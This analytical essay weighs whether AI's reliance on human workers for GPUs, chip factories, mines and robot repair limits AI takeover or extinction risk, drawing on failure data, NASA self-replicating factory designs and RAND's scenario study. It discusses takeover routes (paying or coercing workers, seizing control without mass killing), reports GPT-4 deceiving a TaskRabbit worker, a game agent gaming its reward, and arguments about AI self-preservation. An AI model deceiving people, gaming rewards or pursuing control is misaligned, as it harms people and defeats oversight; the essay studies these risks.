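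Some faults are also hard to find. A GPU with silent data corruption produces wrong results without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers. Finding the causes took several hours to several days.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers maintain Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. They manually reset GPUs, reboot servers and replace GPUs that fail repeatedly. One memory error went on for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted a reset. A better monitoring program could have fixed that, but replacing a dead GPU requires a person or a robot to handle the hardware.

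### How a cluster would shrink without repairs

The Llama 3 figures allow a rough estimate of how long a cluster would last if no one replaced anything. Meta attributed 268 of the 419 interruptions to GPUs, including 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the memory attached to them. If all 16,384 GPUs ran for the full 54 days, they accumulated

16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years

of use. Dividing 268 by 2,424 gives about 0.11 interruptions per GPU per year.

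An interruption does not always mean a lost GPU, however. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two figures for the share of training failures that engineers could clear by restarting on the same hardware: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If these shares also apply to Llama 3's GPU failures, and every other failure is permanent, the yearly loss rate per GPU is between 0.11 × 0.27 ≈ 0.03 and 0.11 × 0.773 ≈ 0.085. This probably overstates the losses, because it counts GPUs that only need a reset as lost.

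If the loss rate stays constant, the share of GPUs still working after t years is

e^(−loss rate × t)

The result depends heavily on whether a server can keep working after one of its eight GPUs fails. If it can't, each failure removes all eight from use, and the loss rate is eight times as high.

| Share of failures that are permanent | Only the failed GPU is lost | The whole server is lost |
|---|---|---|
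| 27% | 97% left after 1 year, 86% after 5 | 79% left after 1 year, 30% after 5 |
| 77.3% | 92% left after 1 year, 65% after 5 | 50% left after 1 year, 3% after 5 |

The right-hand column corresponds to losing roughly 2% to 6% of servers per month at first. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If IBM's percentages refer to servers, they are close to this estimate, though some of those servers presumably recovered without repair.

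The calculation also assumes that power, cooling and networks keep working and that every interruption involves a different GPU. The second assumption is doubtful because, in the B200 cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery*, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions from jobs, although some exclusions were only precautions. If a few bad GPUs also caused many of Llama 3's interruptions, the cluster would shrink more slowly than the table suggests. Ageing would make it shrink faster. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, so the figures for year five may be too high.

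Even in the worst case, half the GPUs would still work after a year, but an unattended grid would almost certainly have failed long before then.

### Chip factories and the move to Arizona

In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers between machines that perform hundreds of processing steps. The people there mostly maintain and adjust the machines and work out why some chips are faulty. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, still employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024.

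Chipmakers rely on suppliers that are hard to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Customers typically wait a year or more for a machine, and ASML's engineers then help keep it running.

If everyone in the chip industry stopped work, data centres would keep running for a while. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so the finished chips on their way to customers would soon run out. AI's total computing power could then only shrink, perhaps at roughly the rates in the table above.

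Restarting production would be difficult, partly because it depends on tacit knowledge. AI Impacts says that much of what chip engineers know exists only in their minds, and that others learn it through apprenticeship and experience. Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, imagines the industry's employees vanishing but leaving behind their machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

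TSMC's factory in Arizona is a partial test of this idea. TSMC announced the factory in 2020 and planned to begin production in 2024. It sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan, many of them for a year or more, to learn on working production lines. In July 2023 it postponed production until 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said that too few local workers had the specialized skills to install the equipment, and TSMC brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan to help train local workers.

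Local trade unions disputed this and accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. TSMC executives also complained about American permits and building rules. The delay is therefore a poor measure of how long it takes to transfer tacit knowledge.

The factory began volume production in late 2024, a little earlier than the revised date. TSMC soon reported that the proportion of working chips was comparable to that at its factories in Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell AI chip wafer made there. At that time, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory.

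TSMC transferred the knowledge in about four years, but it already knew how to make the chips, and it passed on that knowledge by having people work alongside each other. Doing this with only textbooks, the situation Lee has in mind, would have been much harder.

Cotra replies to Lee that she expects companies to train AI systems to do chip technicians' work, because automating it would be profitable. She also thinks AI might become good enough at learning to start badly, consult the textbooks and improve by trial and error. The events in Arizona aren't evidence against her first reply, because TSMC was training people there rather than machines. Her second reply depends on AI becoming that good at learning. Unlike the models that improved at chess, a technician facing a new defect may have only a few ruined wafers to learn from, and each experiment takes time on an expensive machine.

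### Mines, cables and the last 1% of a job

A stoppage at a mine takes longer to affect a data centre. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene halted production around Spruce Pine in North Carolina, the main source of the very pure quartz that manufacturers use to make crucibles for melting silicon. The producers resumed work within weeks, and manufacturers had enough stock to avoid a noticeable shortage of chips. A permanent closure would be more serious, but manufacturers would still have some time to find or make a substitute.

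Mining companies have also automated some of the heaviest work. Driverless lorries and trains carry iron ore in Western Australia, supervised by staff hundreds of kilometres away in Perth. People still maintain the vehicles and deal with whatever the automatic systems can't handle.

Lee thinks work of this kind will keep people necessary for a long time because it is spread across many places. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine gets stuck, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialized machines and hire a person to do the rest. If he is right, the number of workers who support AI could fall a long way, but AI would still depend on those who remain, such as a mechanic who visits an ore-digging robot once a month.

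Current staffing doesn't clearly show whether a machine could do the mechanic's job. A company might employ her because no robot can reach the broken part, or because she costs less than a robot that could. Cotra wants to track over time how many people AI needs, which would help separate these explanations. If robots became much cheaper and companies still sent a mechanic, cost would be a less likely reason.

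## Robot trials and designs for machines that build themselves

If robots are to replace all human mechanics, they will also have to build more robots, because every robot eventually wears out. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out why a machine doesn't have to be more complicated than what it makes, even though a car plant is far more complicated than a car.

### Plans that a machine both follows and copies

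A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a plan of itself. If the plan is one of the machine's parts, it seems that the plan must contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using one plan in two ways. His design combines a description, such as a coded tape, with three machines:

- The constructor (A) reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
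- The copier (B) duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller (C) switches the other two on in turn.

The description covers A, B and C but not itself. The controller has the copier duplicate the description, then has the constructor follow it to build a new A, B and C. Finally, the controller attaches the duplicate to the new set, which can then repeat the process.

If the constructor followed the description but nothing copied it, the offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce. The copier alone would produce only copies of the description. Cells also use DNA in both ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the DNA before they divide.

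The design also allows inherited change. If the description includes a fourth machine, D, that makes bolts, an accidental change to that part of the description gives every later copy a different bolt-maker. Most changes to the parts describing A, B or C leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann developed the idea rigorously for an infinite grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and other researchers completed the details after his death. He only sketched a physical version, in which the machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts and needs no fuel. He admitted that taking the parts for granted might leave out the more important half of the problem.

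How easily a robot can reproduce depends on the parts it is given. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the extreme example of a robot that could "reproduce" very easily because it only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. A robot that assembled others from delivered motors and chips would do more, but would still rely on whoever made the motors and chips. Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine made from its kinds of part, which is more than it needs to copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes the objection that a machine could copy itself with much more limited abilities.

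### A factory for the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group spent about ten weeks in Santa Clara, California, working on projects that included a design for a lunar factory that could build more of itself. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed" sent from Earth. Some robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to pave the site, and others would dig up soil. The factory would extract useful elements from this soil, make parts and assemble them into machines under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, it would make 100 tons of its own components a year.

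Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the design, estimated that the factory could be producing about a million tons a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18, which they thought was roughly the industrial output of all humanity. These figures assume that every factory helps to build the next, so 100 factories finish the 101st in a hundredth of a year. If each factory instead spent a year building its own copy, output would reach about 51,000 tons a year after ten years and 13 million after 18, or about 1/300 of their 18-year estimate.

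Both estimates hold only if the factory can make everything it is built from. Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can supply itself. Freitas and Zachary also include information, because a factory directed by people on Earth cannot reproduce without them, even if it makes every part.

It is hard to achieve full closure because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own, some of which may also be missing. If each kind of part requires, on average, r new kinds of part to make it, the full list has

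starting number of kinds ÷ (1 − r)

entries. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part needs 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The NASA group cited an argument that the list must be finite, because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part. That is true, but a finite list could still include most of the world's industry. Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

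### Why the last few percent cost so much

The group also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the amount of soil needed to make a kilogram of factory is

share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × 0.93)

where 0.93 is the assumed efficiency of extraction. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram to supply its iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a factory that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kg. The same soil can supply several elements, so the hardest one to obtain determines the total.

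The group tried three lists of ingredients for the factory:

| Assumed composition | Elements | Soil per kg of factory | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |
| Average US use of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tons |
| US industrial materials | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tons |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the factory's mass. The group concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10% from Earth as "vitamin parts". But these calculations only compare quantities of elements, and a factory with plenty of silicon would still need a way to turn it into chips.

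Freitas and Zachary report that earlier studies put attainable closure at 90% to 96% for factories in space that would make other products, not copies of themselves. The remaining 4% to 10% might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

If a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of its own mass, each copy still needs 4 tonnes of imports. If the number of factories starts at one and doubles every year, the tenth doubling adds 512 factories and requires 2,048 tonnes of imports. A server with eight advanced GPUs weighs roughly 130 kg, so about 30 servers weigh 4 tonnes. The imports for each factory could therefore include all the computers that control it.

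If the imports stopped, the factory could make no more working copies once it had used up its stock, though 4,000 tonnes would be enough for 1,000 copies. The share of a copy that the factory can make itself, 96%, is a useful figure on the Moon, where the weight of cargo largely determines its cost, but it is a poor measure of how independent an AI system is. Chips have also become much more complicated since 1980, when a leading microprocessor had tens of thousands of transistors, compared with 208 billion in Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

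### What robots could do in 2025

Robots would also have to do the work inside such a factory, ideally including tasks their makers hadn't planned for. Developers are trying to achieve this with general-purpose control models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands for a robot.

In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company ran the test itself and acknowledged that the model often made mistakes. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried an earlier model from the same family with their own objects in their own rooms. That model scored about 42% on average over more than 300 attempts and sometimes froze partway through a task.

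The Toyota Research Institute compared its own models more carefully, in about 1,800 trials on real robots. The people running the trials did not know which model was in control. Models that had already practised many tasks could learn a new one with three to five times less data than models trained from scratch. This gives some support to the expectation that robots will become more adaptable, but a robot in an abandoned factory would still have to collect that smaller amount of data without help. Newer models have probably improved on all these results.

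Deployments test robots for longer, but usually on a narrower range of work. The American company Figure reports that its humanoid robots worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina for 11 months. By the company's account, they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours of running time, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW's staff and other machines did the rest of the work on the cars. Tesla also makes humanoid robots, but Elon Musk said in January 2026 that its factories were not yet making significant use of them.

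Robots have fetched storage tapes in data centres for decades, and four-legged robots patrol some sites. Microsoft researchers have worked on robots that clean and reconnect the optical parts of a network. Replacing a dead GPU is harder to automate, because a technician may have to pull out a heavy server, disconnect cables and cooling pipes, and open it without damaging anything else.

Demonstrations are weaker evidence than deployments because the maker chooses what to show, and sometimes a person is controlling the robot, secretly or openly. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the household robot Neo in October 2025, an employee of its maker, 1X, was operating it through a headset, as the company disclosed. The trial showed that Neo's body could do some chores, but it didn't show that the software could do them without a human operator.

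### Production, faults and repairs

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much it matters that companies already make humanoids in large numbers. The Chinese company Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, and the research firm Omdia estimated that the whole industry shipped about 13,000. Many of these went to laboratories, schools and entertainment companies. Factories installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so humanoids are still a small part of the robot industry.

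Cotra suspects that software is the main reason humanoids are not very useful yet. If she is right, better AI could quickly make thousands of existing robots useful. Lee is more worried about the hardware. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days.

Public evidence on this is thin because few makers of humanoids publish how long their robots run between faults or what repairs cost. Figure reported that the forearm was a leading source of hardware failures at BMW, partly because it packs several joints and a lot of wiring into a small space. This resembles Lee's hypothetical robot, which goes back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn out. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still lists reliability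 and long-term deployment among subjects that need particular attention.

Frequent faults would not necessarily prevent robots from maintaining themselves. What matters is how much robot labour each repair takes:

share of working time spent on repairs = hours of work per repair ÷ hours of running between faults

If a robot runs for 100 hours between faults and each repair takes 10 hours of another robot's time, repairs take up a tenth of the robots' working time. If each repair takes 100 hours, including the work of making the spare part, the robots have no time for anything else. Lee thinks an AI would need far more than a thousand humanoid bodies. He accepts that if it needed only a thousand, it could use ones that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them.

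So far, robots do only the simplest maintenance on themselves. In a 2025 demonstration by the Chinese company UBTech, one of its humanoids swapped its own battery. Replacing a worn finger joint would be a much better test, partly because it requires dexterous hands.

### The argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous. His main reason is that human hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light contact and signal to the brain when an object is slipping or how hard the fingers are pressing. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, and about four times as long with numbed fingertips.

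Brooks thinks this is also a problem for training, because developers often teach robots with videos of people working, and a video does not record the forces on the workers' fingers. When neural networks learned to recognize speech and images, engineers already had good ways of recording sound and light. Brooks says they have nothing comparable for touch, so more videos would not supply the missing data.

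Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentions the common reply that robots can make up for weaker senses with sensors people lack. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than human eyes in some respects, but the car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared or other sensors. Lee, who shares many of Brooks's doubts, adds that people could redesign machines to suit clumsy robot hands, for example with bigger knobs. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks.

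Amazon's warehouses provide some evidence for this reply. The company's Vulcan robot uses force sensors and custom tools to put goods into crowded fabric shelves, and Amazon's researchers report more than 500,000 placements at roughly human speed. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the types of items the company stocks and can ask a person for help with an item it can't move. Vulcan shows that a robot can do useful work by touch without anything like a human hand, but its tools were made for one job, and people still do part of that job.

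The match experiment doesn't entirely support Brooks either, because the person with numb fingers did eventually light the match. For many repairs, a robot could take four times as long without causing problems. But a robot that misjudges its grip may also break the part it is repairing. Redesigning a workplace also takes work, and a robot that can only use large knobs can't install them in an old power station.

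Having a skilled person try a task by controlling the robot remotely is a fairly simple way to find out whether hands or software are holding robots back at that task. If the person succeeds, the robot's body is good enough and its software is the obstacle. If the person fails even after practice, better software alone is unlikely to help. Cotra would also like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or price.

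### The last 1% of a task

Even if robots could do 99% of a task, removing the person who does the rest might stop all of it. If a job has 100 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it will complete the whole job without help only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete 99% of jobs, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.99% of the time, making a hundredth as many mistakes.

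Machines may also need help in many different places, as Lee points out. If each machine needs help for one per cent of a 40-hour week, or 24 minutes, one full-time worker could help a hundred machines in one hall, but not machines at a hundred remote mines.

Self-driving taxis show that companies can sometimes automate the last part, but that doing so takes a long time. Lee says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several cities, but people still advise the cars remotely in confusing situations, and others clean and repair them.

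Lee also found that a machine can work well and still spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects repairs, human help and thin profits all contributed. This is only weak evidence about what robots can do, though it is better evidence about how quickly companies will replace people with them.

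Plans for "unmanned" factories have had a similar limitation since the 1970s. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese study of a factory that would need 10 people instead of about 750. They also describe a robot-making plant that Japan's Fanuc planned to open with 100 supervisory staff. Fanuc expected to need about half as many people per dollar of output as the plant's annual output grew from $70 million to $300 million, but the total would still have doubled to 200.

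To tell whether machines are taking over the last part, it would therefore help to record:

- the total number of people a site needs, including remote operators, repair crews and suppliers
- how often they intervene per thousand hours of operation
- how long the site keeps running when nobody enters or gives instructions
- whether its robots can diagnose and repair faults in one another, including faults nobody planned for.

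Lee thinks rising sales of humanoids would be the best early warning, because he expects specialized machines to keep needing human help. Cotra would instead count any kind of machine that took over more of the work of producing AI. Her approach seems better, because a company could automate a repair by redesigning the equipment so that a simple machine could swap a whole module. Sales of humanoids might also rise for years while people still repaired them.

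### From one factory to an economy

A successful demonstration shows that a machine can do a certain task, but not how often it fails. A long deployment can show how often it fails, but only under the conditions at one site. Neither can show what would happen if the suppliers disappeared. Even if Figure's robots had loaded metal parts perfectly for a decade, that would not be evidence that robots could mine the ore, roll the steel or make their own replacement forearms.

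Designs on paper have nearly the opposite strengths to robot trials. The NASA group considered mining, energy, repair and manufacturing together, and its method can expose a missing part before anyone builds anything. But its numbers were rough estimates for machines that did not exist. Freitas and Gilbreath also note that a system must be able to make its parts and make them fast enough. A factory that took 12 years to replace all its bearings would fail if the bearings wore out in 10, even if its plans were complete.

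*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, including self-repair, spare parts and energy supply. The list shows how much a robot demonstration leaves out. Yamakawa also had language models rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, and concluded that complete independence could take more than a century. These ratings are much less useful than the list, because language models mostly repeat opinions from their training data and nobody checked their answers against engineering results.

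The best evidence that machines can make all the machines they need is the world economy, which already does this with billions of people in it. Small experiments could start to remove the people. For example, a company could lock everyone out of a robot factory for a year, allow no remote control, and deliver only raw materials and electricity. If the factory repaired its machines and built working copies of them, including their chips, that would be strong evidence that a whole industrial economy could run without people. If the company had to deliver the chips, the trial would still show that robots could do a lot of maintenance, but the factory would depend on the chip industry and everyone who works in it.

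## Scenario analyses of whether dependence on people limits the threat

If a robot factory still needed people to make its chips, an AI that killed everyone would eventually run out of working hardware. Some writers conclude that a sensible AI would leave people alive. Nobody can test this by experiment, so the evidence consists mostly of scenarios, in which analysts imagine a course of events and work out what it would require.

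The dependence argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI runs on hardware that people power, repair and replace.
- A capable AI would know this.
- It would want to keep running.
- So it would not destroy the people it needs.

Records from data centres and chip factories support the claim about hardware, at least for now. The claims about what an AI would know and want are harder to check because they concern machines that don't exist yet.

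### Mutualism, suicide and omnipotence

Richards and colleagues made the best-known version of the argument in 2023, in reply to the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out less intelligent ones. They point out that plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, although many of the animals that died out were presumably cleverer than plants. They say one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI does none of these at present, because people supply its resources, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build.

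They compare AI's need for people with people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. They therefore expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, to be much more likely than competition.

The comparison with plants is less reassuring than intended. People cannot live without plants, but they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. They tend the most useful plants in fields, and decide which ones to breed and when to cut them down. An AI that treated people as farmers treat wheat would preserve humanity, but few people would call that safe.

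AI Impacts bases its version of the argument on the AI's self-interest instead of evolution. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who thinks that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would lose too, because killing everyone would be suicide. The AI might believe it could run power stations and chip factories by itself, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because it is much easier to find out whether an AI is making chips than whether it is lying about its goals.

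Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues against the idea of an all-powerful machine in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. According to Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, he thinks people who fear AGI make three mistakes. They assume that a machine's intelligence can become limitlessly general, they attribute desires and a wish for self-preservation to something people built, and they assume that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. He calls the last of these the fallacy of omnipotence. An AI would need robots to act for it, as well as a power source and other infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre alone cannot get them.

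Mueller reaches much the same conclusion as Richards and colleagues, but their reasons are incompatible. Richards and colleagues' argument works only if an AI values its own survival, and Mueller says that machines have no such motive. If he is correct, self-preservation would give an AI no reason either to attack people or to spare them. One of his own examples is a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but went round in circles because that earned more points. He attributes this to a badly designed reward and says that programmers can fix such problems. They can in a video game, but a program with no desires could do a lot of damage in a power station before anyone fixed it.

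Intelligence does not bring unlimited physical power, but an AI can do serious harm with much less. In 2026, AI agents that depended entirely on people for their hardware broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most systematic study of the question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Michael Vermeer led the study, working with an engineer and a mathematician, and explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

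A RAND team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarizes the results. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not tell whether disease was a likely route or rule it out. They thought that deliberate changes to the climate could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear what part AI would play. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for an AI to cause extinction, but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

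The team also identified four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI trying to kill everyone would need to be able to keep running without people, because after killing most of humanity it would still have to find the survivors, many of whom would be isolated or hiding. By then, the team says, the infrastructure that AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

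This argument differs from that of Richards and colleagues and is in one respect better, because it does not assume that an AI wants to survive. Even an AI that did not care about its own future would fail to cause extinction if it lost power partway through.

The argument assumes that the AI would have to keep acting until extinction was complete. That seems right for disease, but some climate changes last for centuries after whoever caused them is gone. In The Sociable's summary, RAND's list of minimum capabilities for the climate scenario includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction, but not survival without maintainers. Vermeer nevertheless says an AI lacking any of the four would fail. Survival without people is probably necessary for some routes to extinction but not for others.

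We also cannot infer much about how likely an outcome is from a list of its necessary conditions. Suppose each of RAND's four requirements has a 90% chance of being met if the earlier ones are. The chance that an AI meets all four is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each chance is 10%, the result is one in 10,000. We cannot learn from scenario analysis which of these is closer to the truth. But the chance of meeting all four cannot be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one. If survival without people is necessary and impossible today, the risk of extinction by these routes is currently zero, whatever an AI's aims are.

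RAND does not estimate the probability of extinction. Vermeer says his team doubted that such forecasts, which often range from 0% to 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers.

Extinction-risk campaigners have criticised the study for giving no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. This is a fair criticism of the study's approach, since three people may fail to describe a scenario because they haven't thought of it. But it is hard to know what better approach the critics would use, because nobody can list what a machine cleverer than everyone alive would invent, and an unknown method isn't evidence of anything until someone describes it.

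### Taking control without killing everyone

The campaigners' better objection is that RAND asked about the wrong outcome, since those who seize power seldom kill all the people they want to rule. The campaigners cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By their figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about 0.013% of the population. They think an AI could take control in a similar way and then have as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone else.

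Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, and the Dutch had been fighting it for four days, so the percentage is not a guide to what an AI would need. But the distinction between control and extinction is important, because Vermeer excluded catastrophes and the collapse of society from his definition of an extinction threat. He notes that even if 99.99% of people died, more than 800,000 would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI could therefore rule the world, or kill nearly everyone in it, and still not meet RAND's standard for an extinction threat. This doesn't make RAND's conclusion wrong, but people who take it as general reassurance are misreading it.

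Needing people's labour is also different from needing their consent. The German occupiers depended on Dutch railway workers, who mostly kept the trains running for four years. In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a strike, and about 30,000 of them stopped work. The Germans brought in some of their own railway staff to run the trains they needed most, and retaliated by blocking food shipments to the west of the country. The blockade, a fuel shortage and a hard winter led to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. The workers had power over the occupiers, but they took years to use it together, and their own country suffered most when they did.

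An AI could also pay people. AI Impacts argues that it would be hard to enslave or persuade everyone with the necessary skills, because they are numerous and spread across many countries, but these people already work for wages. A copper miner in Chile doesn't have to approve of whoever eventually uses the copper, or even know who it is. An AI with enough money, or with control of a few large companies, could rely on the same arrangement. This would work only while there was still an economy in which wages were worth having, so it is an option for an AI that takes control and leaves society running, but not for one that has just killed most people.

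AI systems have already gotten people to do things for them in small, documented cases. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude could ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves, and the shop was charged an hourly fee for their work. The staff knew they were working for an AI because they had helped set up the experiment.

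In an earlier case, researchers testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The job was online, and researchers carried out some of the steps for the model. Neither case comes close to running a mine, but the TaskRabbit worker did the job without knowing who the customer was.

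Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it. They recommend teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies train their staff to recognize fraudulent emails. That should help against scams, but it would not help much if the AI offered an engineer an ordinary job at a good salary building a real power plant.

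### How many people AI needs

The protection that dependence gives people depends on how many of them AI needs. Cotra and Lee discuss this, and Cotra's guess for today is tens of millions. If we take 30 million and a world population of 8.2 billion, that is

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37%

or about one person in 270. On a narrow reading, an AI that understood its needs perfectly would have no selfish reason to protect the other 269.

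The count of 30 million is too narrow, because those people need others to feed, house, heal and teach them, and to replace them when they retire. If each depended on nine others, the total would be 300 million, or nearly 4% of humanity. Nine is only an illustration, since nobody has worked out the real number. The chip industry may also need its other customers, because makers of phones, cars and washing machines help pay for the mines, ships and machine tools that AI companies rely on.

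Whether AI kept running would also depend on who died. If a disaster killed 99% of people at random, 82 million would survive, but they would include only about 300,000 of the original 30 million workers, scattered across thousands of workplaces. AI would almost certainly stop running, so the dependence argument applies to indiscriminate killing on this scale as well as to extinction. The argument is much weaker for smaller or more selective disasters. One that killed 10% of people at random would kill 820 million, far more than any war in history, but would leave about 27 million of the workers alive.

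The number of people AI needs will probably fall as companies automate more of the work. Cotra thinks it could plausibly fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the rest. Lee doubts this because the remaining work would be spread over so many mines, cables and crawl spaces. He isn't sure whether AI would need millions of people or hundreds of millions, but he is confident it would need more than thousands.

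Cotra and Lee agree that an AI could direct people who need no expertise of their own, which may matter more than their disagreement. Cotra asks Lee to imagine people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks such a society would become technically possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would not put up with it, and he thinks it would require tens of millions of people.

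Cotra cares how many workers an AI would need because the number affects how it might take over. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, it might be able to rely on a few people it could coerce or who were willing to join it. Paying 30 million people $20,000 a year would cost $600 billion, while paying 5,000 people $100,000 a year would cost $500 million, which many companies could afford. A small workforce would help the rest of humanity in some ways, since each worker would be harder to replace and a strike by a few dozen could do a lot of damage. But a few thousand people are also easier to watch, bribe or threaten than tens of millions.

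### Mistakes, indifference and misuse

Even if an AI needed people, it might not realize how much. In 1958, the Chinese government began a campaign to kill sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also ate insects, which multiplied and damaged crops as the sparrows died. The campaign probably worsened one of the deadliest famines in history, and the government dropped sparrows from its list of pests in 1960, while the famine was still going on. Officials had wanted to increase the food supply but did not understand how much the harvest depended on sparrows.

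An AI could make a similar mistake about people, particularly about their tacit knowledge, because textbooks don't list what they leave out. AI Impacts would answer that an AI should test its abilities before risking its existence on them. A cautious AI that knew the limits of its knowledge would probably do that. But some current language models answer confidently when the evidence is thin, and a more capable system might still do the same in an unfamiliar situation.

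An AI might also not care whether it kept running. AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to this objection, which is that an AI without long-term goals would have no reason to preserve itself, but would also have less reason to seize resources or remove people who stood in its way. This weakens both the case for fearing the AI and the case that its dependence on people keeps them safe. AI Impacts admits that the answer is incomplete, because some people do kill others and then themselves.

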